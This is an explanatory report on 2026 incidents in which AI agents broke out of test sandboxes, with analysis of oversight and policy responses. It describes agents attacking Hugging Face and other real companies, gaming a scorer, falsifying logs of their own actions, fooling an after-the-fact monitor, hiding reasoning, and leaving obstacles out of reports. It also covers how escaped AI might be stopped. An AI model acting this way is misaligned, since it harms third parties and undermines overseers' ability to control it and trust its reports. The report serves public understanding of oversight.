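Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". By nearly every measure Anthropic had, it was the best-aligned model the company had trained, but its skill made its rare failures more serious. According to *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, these failures generally involved taking reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases earlier versions seemed to hide what they had done. One early version left its sandbox during a test.

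Anthropic looked for partners whose software so many people depend on that an attack could be catastrophic, and many of them now use the model to write fixes for it. A misaligned model could do more damage there than almost anywhere else, for example by adding a flaw that reviewers overlook, so if misalignment had been the main worry, Anthropic would have needed to choose partners in nearly the opposite way. To guard against a misaligned model, a partner's staff would have to check everything it writes.

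Monitoring would also have to change. Anthropic can catch misuse by looking at what customers ask for, but to catch a misaligned model it has to look at what the model did beyond what they asked, which may be hard to find among thousands of steps on a partner's own network. Closing the account would stop the model only if somebody noticed in time and the model had not already copied itself elsewhere. Anthropic did not think Mythos Preview posed much danger of this kind, but it warned in the system card that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

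## The 2026 safety tests that reached real systems

To find out how well a model can hack, a company has to let it attack something. Testers usually build fictional targets on an isolated network and switch off the public version's safeguards, which would hide what the model can do. This leaves isolation as almost the only protection for real systems. In 2026 the isolation failed, or turned out never to have been in place, in tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

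### An escape on request

The first of these cases to become public was an escape that Anthropic disclosed in April, when it announced Project Glasswing. Researchers had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in a sandbox and told it to try to get out and to signal if it succeeded. They expected it to fail. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, the model got past the controls on outgoing traffic and sent an email.

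Announcing the breach was part of the model's task, so nobody had to detect it, and no damage is known. The sandbox was weaker than the researchers had thought. But the model had been told to leave, so its escape is poor evidence of what models do when their developers expect them to stay contained. The events of July were better evidence of that.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in separate sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. Their main permitted connection was to an internal server that supplied software packages.

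The agents got past that server through a previously unknown flaw, which they first used on 8 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Once on the internet, they broke into Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after their first foothold.

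Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its research systems, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public a day later. It stopped the test, rebuilt the affected machines, removed the package server from that environment and locked away the weights of the main model involved, an unreleased research model trained to be unusually persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

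### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches a somewhat stranger conclusion. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could break into the target software through the specified flaw. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

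The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained these flags, so they did not simply submit them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The Mario player that Babcock and colleagues imagined had much the same motive as these agents.

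The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that these were all small tests that were easy to notice. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. That is mildly reassuring, but a falsified record would mislead anyone who relied on it, whatever the agent intended.

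METR had three investigators at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove unpublished information from their report. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, and they could not run the main model themselves. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. For events before and after that week, outsiders have only OpenAI's account.

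Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly it told them what was off limits.

### The alarms before the attack

By OpenAI's account, there had been signs of trouble for two months. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on the package server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the time it happened. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same thing, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package server became unavailable, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaw and resumed the tests on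 7 July, but the agents got out through a different flaw the next day.

The monitoring worked at least twice, but the people who received the alarms did not understand them. The managers responsible for incidents did not yet know how much the agents were communicating.

The sandboxes failed at least two of Babcock and colleagues' requirements for a container. Agents in separate tests signalled to each other through a service that supplied software, making it the kind of leak Lampson described. Information also carried over from one test to another. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access. Something may also have carried over in the main model's weights, because it was being trained during the weeks when the notes and internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this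 behaviour.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI calls the incident a rare and unexpected combination of events, but concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The alarms of June and July seem to help the state's case, since they came from the same kind of test and one revealed a serious breach. But OpenAI says that no group of AI agents was previously known to have attacked anyone without authorisation.

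### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it suspended all its hacking tests and began searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth turned up in August, in a set of transcripts the search had missed.

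In each test, the model had to find a flag hidden on a fictional company's network. According to the instructions, the network was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. The models did not have to get past any barrier to go online.

| Model | Damage | What it did about signs that the target was real |
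|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Tried to abandon the task but was unable to |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company that shared a name with the imaginary target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used one victim's credentials to reach a security company's database | Decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
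| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the company was real and stopped |

Anthropic had contacted two of the first three victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. The malicious package was publicly available for about an hour before the software registry's own security system removed it.

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. In September it withdrew part of that explanation after rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts with different evidence. Clearer evidence that Mythos 5 was on the real internet did not meaningfully change what the model did, although it became more willing to admit that someone might be harmed. It stopped only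 when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned, both because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and because they pursued the task recklessly.

The internal model's decision to stop also looks less encouraging than it first did, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This is a real improvement, but the newer models said before acting that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do outside one.

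Anthropic also tested whether its new monitoring would have caught the incidents. The live version, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. The AI-box experiment involved a human gatekeeper, but a model can evidently persuade an automated one too, and this model did so without addressing the monitor.

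### One contractor and four laboratories

Irregular was also running the tests in which models from Meta and Google reached real companies. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave Meta's model, Muse Spark, access to the internet. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's system. Meta said that the model had not escaped a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack, and told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after its investigation.

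Google's case happened in May but became public only on 18 September. A Gemini model gained access to three companies' systems, which it treated as part of the test. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes a Google executive as saying the model stopped each time it realised that the company was real. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model reportedly took no information. Google made sure the companies knew, and Irregular changed its procedures.

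EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) identifies Irregular as the operator in another incident, which involved OpenAI models and which OpenAI reported on 4 August. Johnson's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (2026) reports that Irregular, in its own review, blamed human oversight but maintained that models need internet access for testers to measure their hacking ability fully.

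Most of the incidents at the four companies come from one contractor's tests, so counting each as a separate failure would overstate how widely containment is failing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) asks whether the leading laboratories have all crossed the same threshold of capability. The shared contractor is at least as good an explanation for why the cases appeared together, although weaker models would presumably have done less with an open connection. The shared source is not reassuring in itself. Turchin's objectors had warned that barriers tend to fail together, and here one mistake removed the same barrier for several of the companies that build the most capable models.

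In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal testing standards and for containment and disclosure requirements. The office wrote that the models had succeeded in gaining unauthorised internet access. That is accurate for OpenAI's agents, but Irregular's tests had left the connection open. The two faults need different remedies. Testers can check beforehand whether a machine is connected to the internet, but no checklist would have included the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server.

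Checking the connection would not have helped in a separate case at AISI, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. AISI reported on 4 August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. According to EDRM, AISI said that these attempts failed, that it found no resulting harm and that nothing had escaped from a sandbox.

### Claude's actions on real websites

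On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers a wider and mostly milder group of cases. During tests and employees' own work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The barriers were mostly restrictions on what the model could do rather than a missing connection, and in most cases Claude worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

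In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Haiku models are Anthropic's small, cheap models, so the incident did not require unusual ability. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

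### How late people noticed

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 1 week |
| Gemini | May | Late July | 2 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's police tip | July | Not given exactly | Up to 2 months |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | Up to 3 months |
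| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 7 months |

OpenAI found out fastest, partly because its agents had also attacked its own systems. Anthropic had no alarm. OpenAI's announcement prompted it to reread transcripts, where it found its own incidents, and it told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says it notified all the affected laboratories in late July. One widely publicised break-in therefore probably led to the discovery of most of the others, and without it the January incident might still be unknown.

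Delays like these would make follow-up monitoring useless against a system that needed only days to do serious harm. In the hacking tests, unlike in ordinary use, each company had kept records of what its models did and had every reason to read them, but nobody was reading them as the tests ran. Anthropic says live monitoring and a proper check of the connections would have revealed the problem sooner, and neither requires a scientific advance.

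Even a low rate of trouble produces incidents when companies run so many tests. Six runs among the 141,006 in Anthropic's first search broke into real organisations, which is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who ran a thousand tests would have about a 96% chance of no break-in. Anthropic ran enough of them to get six. (The runs were not independent, since four were attempts at the same test, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

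### How far the limited damage is reassuring

No one is known to have been physically hurt, and the stolen data was a small part of what the victims held. Anthropic found that in the four hacking incidents, Claude never copied itself to outside computers, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, but the models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end the episode by stopping them. None of these cases therefore raised the problem of how to stop an AI that has permanently escaped, which RAND has studied.

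There is also some evidence that the public versions are safer. OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and software that customers get could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise systems in ExploitGym. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked its first three incidents. The companies ran these experiments themselves, after the event, but a model stripped of its safeguards and told to hack would plausibly behave worse than one helping with ordinary office work.

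The other reassuring fact is that the systems were mostly trying to do what they had been asked. None of the investigations found a model trying to escape as an end in itself. This is evidence against the picture of AI as a prisoner waiting to get out, as in Vinge's locked house. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, which never required a malicious goal. OpenAI's agents behaved much as instrumental convergence would predict, gathering credentials, administrator powers and allies to pass an exam. This suggests that a mundane goal offers little protection when a system is persistent and its task is impossible.

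One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". Christiano expected this sort of event to come before anything worse. The companies responded with stricter isolation and more monitoring. It is less certain that they will learn fast enough, given that OpenAI had restarted its tests two days after finding agents in control of a server.

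### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic said in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, up from "very low" in its previous report. METR examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of their safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

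This is little comfort to anyone who relies on containment. Suppose that a test leads to catastrophe only if the isolation fails, the system then does something harmful, and it is capable enough for the harm to be catastrophic. If the chances, to use invented numbers, are one in ten, one in ten and one in 10,000, the overall risk is one in a million. If a stronger model raises the last chance to one in ten, the risk becomes one in a thousand, although the sandbox and the model's behaviour are no worse than before. METR's judgement rests on the chance of sufficient capability being small. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that the chance of isolation failing is not small, and they give some reason to worry about the behaviour too.

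The same reasoning shows that exposing a general AI to the world is not enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. In July, hundreds of agents with their safeguards off had access to the internet for days, worked together and took control of other people's machines. They caused the sort of damage that a competent criminal gang might, and people repaired it. Any version of the argument that leaves out how capable the system is must therefore be wrong. This does not refute Yudkowsky's version, because he claims only that exposure is fatal above some level of capability. METR did not estimate where that level lies or how soon a model might reach it.

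Anyone who counts on a model being too weak to be dangerous has to reassess that for each stronger model. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

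## Models the laboratories keep for internal use

The strongest models now exist only inside the companies that made them. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November by the news site Axios. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their latest internal models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

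One proposal is to keep future models for internal use only. This would prevent the public from misusing them, but it would not isolate them, because employees would still use them for real work.

### Which claims have evidence behind them

Mills does not name the two dozen sources. That is a large number for a story of this kind, which makes outright invention unlikely. But it is a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and the most worried employees are probably the most willing to talk to a reporter. Sources familiar with the debate also may not have tested the models themselves.

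Public evidence supports some of what they said:

| Claim | Public evidence | What rests on anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models are far ahead of public ones | An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis | How far ahead they are in general |
| Internal models are difficult or impossible to control in tests | OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed break-ins by unreleased models | That control may be impossible |
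| The most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story | OpenAI reports that a released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests | That stronger internal models do this too, and how often |
| Executives may put profit ahead of safety | None directly; OpenAI has held back one model at some cost | The employees' fear itself |

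The claim that control may be impossible has the least support. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", but this was a prediction about future models. Mills also notes that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reason was the model's poor results in alignment tests. In those tests, it deceived people more readily than its predecessors had and was more likely to overstep its limits to get a task done.

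Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt but thought OpenAI deserved a fair amount of credit. The company was about to hold its annual developer event, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it to the public, but kept most of what it had built. It said it would keep using the same base model (the network before the later training that shapes its behaviour) to make further versions of GPT-6.

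The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

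That last finding makes the improvement over GPT-6.1 hard to interpret. OpenAI may have corrected the deception in seven weeks, or the newer model may partly have become better at behaving well in tests. Mowshowitz argues that if a model is more capable and better at recognizing tests but only matches an earlier model's scores, developers are falling behind.

GPT-6 Astra was not a demanding standard of comparison either. Jackson cites AISI simulations in which it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers. If a new model can pass by being about as well aligned as the last one, the baseline moves with each release, as it does in the marginal-risk test for open weights.

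### OpenAI's rules for research and staff use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI concedes that its stricter demands for evidence slow releases.

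During research, the company trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of the sandboxes. If a model does reach the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Staff can also order a job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. The output also stops if the control system fails.

These measures had a real test in September, when monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it fixed the error. This was a much better response than in July, when staff resumed tests soon after finding a serious breach. But the model still gained internet access two months after OpenAI began strengthening its sandboxes.

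The controls change once employees start using a model. Before giving them a version with access to the internet and company systems, OpenAI checks that the model behaves as intended and that monitors can detect unsafe actions. An internet connection is a clear warning sign during research but normal during staff use, so the monitors have to distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. This is much harder, and it depends partly on reading the models' reasoning, which they are getting better at disguising.

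An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. Internal use may be riskier than public release in one respect, because an employee's agent may work on the developer's code, security and safety tests, while a customer's agent normally works on the customer's files.

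### A model that helps to build the next one

Apollo Research's 2025 primer on internal deployment, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, treats research on AI as the most worrying internal use. A laboratory can assign its newest model to write training code, design experiments and judge their results. If this produces a better model sooner, the laboratory can give that model the same work, and the process speeds up. People check a shrinking share of the work because there is more of it and checking takes human time.

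A misaligned model in this position could do harm without escaping. For example, it could introduce a flaw into the code that scores its successor's answers, so that training rewarded the wrong behaviour. The flaw could also be unintentional. A model that takes shortcuts to get high scores might build tests that can be passed with the same shortcuts, and the next model would learn to use them. Withholding the first model from the public would not stop the flaw from reaching a model the company later released.

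GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, its voluntary rules on severe risks, defines that level roughly as giving every OpenAI researcher an assistant as good as a capable mid-career engineer. The next level, "Critical", means fully automated AI research. The wording "first public model" leaves open whether an internal model reached "High" earlier.

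Under the framework, OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans" only for Critical models. The safeguards required for a High model that the company never releases therefore depend largely on whether staff use counts as deployment. The review that OpenAI now requires before staff use partly closes this gap, but the company wrote that rule and can change it.

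### Protecting the weights from theft

Withholding a model gives rivals more reason to steal its weights. Rivals can imitate a public model by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs, though OpenAI says it made this harder for GPT-6.2. They can't distill a model they can't query, so theft becomes their main way to get it.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. They also described five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Much of their advice is for companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people read them and make every program that accesses them harder to attack.

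Another defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which makes such large files slow to steal. Anthropic reported doing this in 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, as one of more than a hundred security measures for its strongest models at the time. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying it would take about 12 days, which would give security staff a reasonable chance of noticing.

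Heavy internal use makes it harder to keep this limit low. If 10,000 agents each write 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, their ordinary output is four megabytes a second. The limit can't be lower than that, and a thief who could use all of it would need only about three days to copy the weights. These numbers are invented, and real systems can separate the agents' text from other traffic. The thief could also be one of the agents. In July, OpenAI's agents collected credentials and administrator access on the company's own research systems. A person stealing weights would want these first.

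Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow time for more security. Security should come before training, because weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist, whether or not the company releases the model.

### Power without an audience

Apollo Research's other main concern is that a company could gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. A business expanding quickly normally has to hire people, who can object, resign or talk to reporters. A company whose internal model does most of the research could grow far more capable with few visible signs. Employees are an important check in the case Mills describes, since the public knows about the dispute only because some of them spoke.

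Rivals have usually caught up with the leading company within months, but that was when companies sold their best models to almost everyone. Suppose a company is six months ahead, keeps its strongest model to itself, and uses it to do research one and a half times as fast as its rivals. In a year it would make eighteen months of progress at the rivals' pace, so its lead would double to a year. The longer lead would give it more time to work on safety, as Yudkowsky wanted, but would also make the company harder for anyone else to restrain.

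Secrecy also hides faults. Jackson complains that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. OpenAI now lets employees flag incidents for possible disclosure, but disagreements go to the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI respond to the worry about power by pointing to competition, which they think gives people choice and helps prevent concentration. They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Competition makes it less likely that one company will dominate the others, but it does less for the public if all the competitors keep their best models for internal use, because a few companies would then share the power instead of one holding it.

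A more practical reply is to share a model's results but not the model itself. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) describes one version, in which companies offer limited products for work and science. This can work well. Mathematicians could check every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without access to the Claude model that found it, though few other answers are so easy to check. The company would also still choose which questions its model worked on and see the results before anyone else.

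Releasing a model is an imperfect way to spread power, because the company that hosts it can set prices and refuse customers. If a model is dangerous, it makes more sense to release information about it instead. Outsiders could learn that the model exists, what it can do and what the staff use it for, without getting access to it. Apollo Research recommends a similar approach, with written policies on who may use a model internally and for what, oversight of those decisions, and disclosure to selected outsiders, including emergency plans agreed with governments.

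### Evaluators and auditors

Someone has to check what the companies disclose. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that four outside organisations would examine, from inside the company, its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The four are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire specialise in how models work internally and how they behave. The agreed procedures cover secure on-site access, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

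This should give outsiders more time than the few days METR's investigators had after the July attack. They can look for problems in models that nobody intends to release, which ordinary pre-release testing would miss. But their access depends on OpenAI, which could presumably stop inviting them. METR has acknowledged that wanting future invitations influenced how it worded its July findings.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require inside evaluators. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to their own advantage. Expensive requirements can keep out small competitors, but the objection is weaker here because few small companies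 can afford to train the models in question.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have no common standard for the first month. Auditors are well suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, such as limits on who can copy the weights, but less suited to judging whether a model is misaligned, which specialists cannot yet do reliably.

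Jackson thinks none of this would be enough without a government able to decide whether a model is safe to release. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but that no private company should make such decisions, because any company can gain by releasing a model while a more careful rival holds back. A reader replied that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. The two positions are compatible if a government can forbid a release but never order one. Both positions concern release, so neither covers a model that a laboratory keeps for internal use.

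After Mills's report, some Democratic lawmakers called for faster action. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants Congress to oversee the laboratories and the public to hear directly from the worried employees. Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until next year indefensible.

### A waiting period

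Amodei's most specific proposal for internal use is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Testing a model before public release does not address the danger that it could influence its successor before researchers have studied it. The wait would give them time to study it first.

The faster research is moving, the more a fixed wait slows it. If a laboratory needs six months to build each much stronger model, waiting 60 to 90 days lengthens the cycle by a third to a half. If automation cut the six months to one, the same wait would limit the laboratory to three or four such models a year instead of twelve. This seems an advantage over requiring a fixed number of tests, because the wait would restrain a runaway acceleration much more than ordinary progress.

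A 90-day waiting period for "much stronger" models would be easy to evade without a good definition of that term. A laboratory could make five small improvements instead of one large one and never have to wait. The wait is useful only if people can find problems during it, and a model that recognises tests may appear just as safe after 90 days as on the first day. Someone could also steal the model's weights during the wait.

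### Stopping training altogether

Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills want the companies to stop training new models. The activist Melanie D'Arrigo called on people to "pull the plug", arguing that the companies' profits are not worth the risk. Anthropic itself says that withholding a model leaves most of its dangers in place. If so, there is some logic in not creating it. No decision about release could have prevented the danger from the models that attacked Hugging Face.

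Altman and Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, citing scientific discovery, treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks. Amodei also opposes a general pause, though he wants governments to be able to block particular training runs. Their companies earn their money from new models, so their opposition is unsurprising, but the benefits they mention are real. If one company stopped while the others continued, it would achieve little, and existing models would remain in use and open to theft.

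OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September shows that a company can stop to deal with a specific problem and then resume. A longer pause would also need a condition for resuming. One possible condition comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a laboratory continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of detailed argument from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

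OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new behaviour appears at each level of ability. If a regulator insisted on the aviation standard now, probably no laboratory could meet it, so the requirement would in effect halt training, which OpenAI's leaders oppose. A looser standard would let training continue, but someone would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and the companies now decide that themselves.

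## RAND's study of how to stop an AI that has escaped

Once a copy of an AI system runs on computers outside its developer's control, the developer can no longer switch it off. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape from breaking out of a test environment and from breaking into somebody else's systems. By October 2026 models had done both of the latter, but full escape was still hypothetical.

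Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined what a government could do about an escaped AI in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes an extreme case, in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. It may also be able to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer assesses three measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and software built to fight the AI. He calls the analysis preliminary. It does not cover local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, or attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

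### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that causes a voltage surge in wires on the ground. The surge can destroy electronics, so a government might use such a weapon against the computers the AI runs on. The surge could also damage the power grid that supplies them.

One detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. Nobody can find out how much damage the pulses would do without setting them off.

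People would suffer enormously, because they would lose much of their own power, communications and computing. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover faster than they did. Other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like a first strike, and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. If the government knew where the AI was running, cutting the power there would probably be better.

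### Shutting down the internet

The aim of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and existing copies from coordinating. The internet has no single off switch, because engineers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers three methods, which a government could combine.

| Method | Main obstacle | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
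| The largest networks stop announcing the routes that traffic should take | The government would need control of nearly all of these networks, and most are probably outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
| Operators shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run the servers, and other computers keep copies of their records | Use the numerical addresses directly |
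| Crews disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are over 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned cables, plus satellites and private links | Send traffic over whatever remains |

Vermeer thinks the second method may be the most practical, since nine of the twelve organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups of website names would fail after about a day, but the names exist for people's convenience, and a capable AI might not need them. He considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time, although disabling the busiest sites would slow traffic considerably.

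People would lose services that depend on the internet, including payments, traffic control and parts of the emergency services and industry. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise this work without the internet.

### Software that fights the AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of counter-AI software, neither of which exists yet. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

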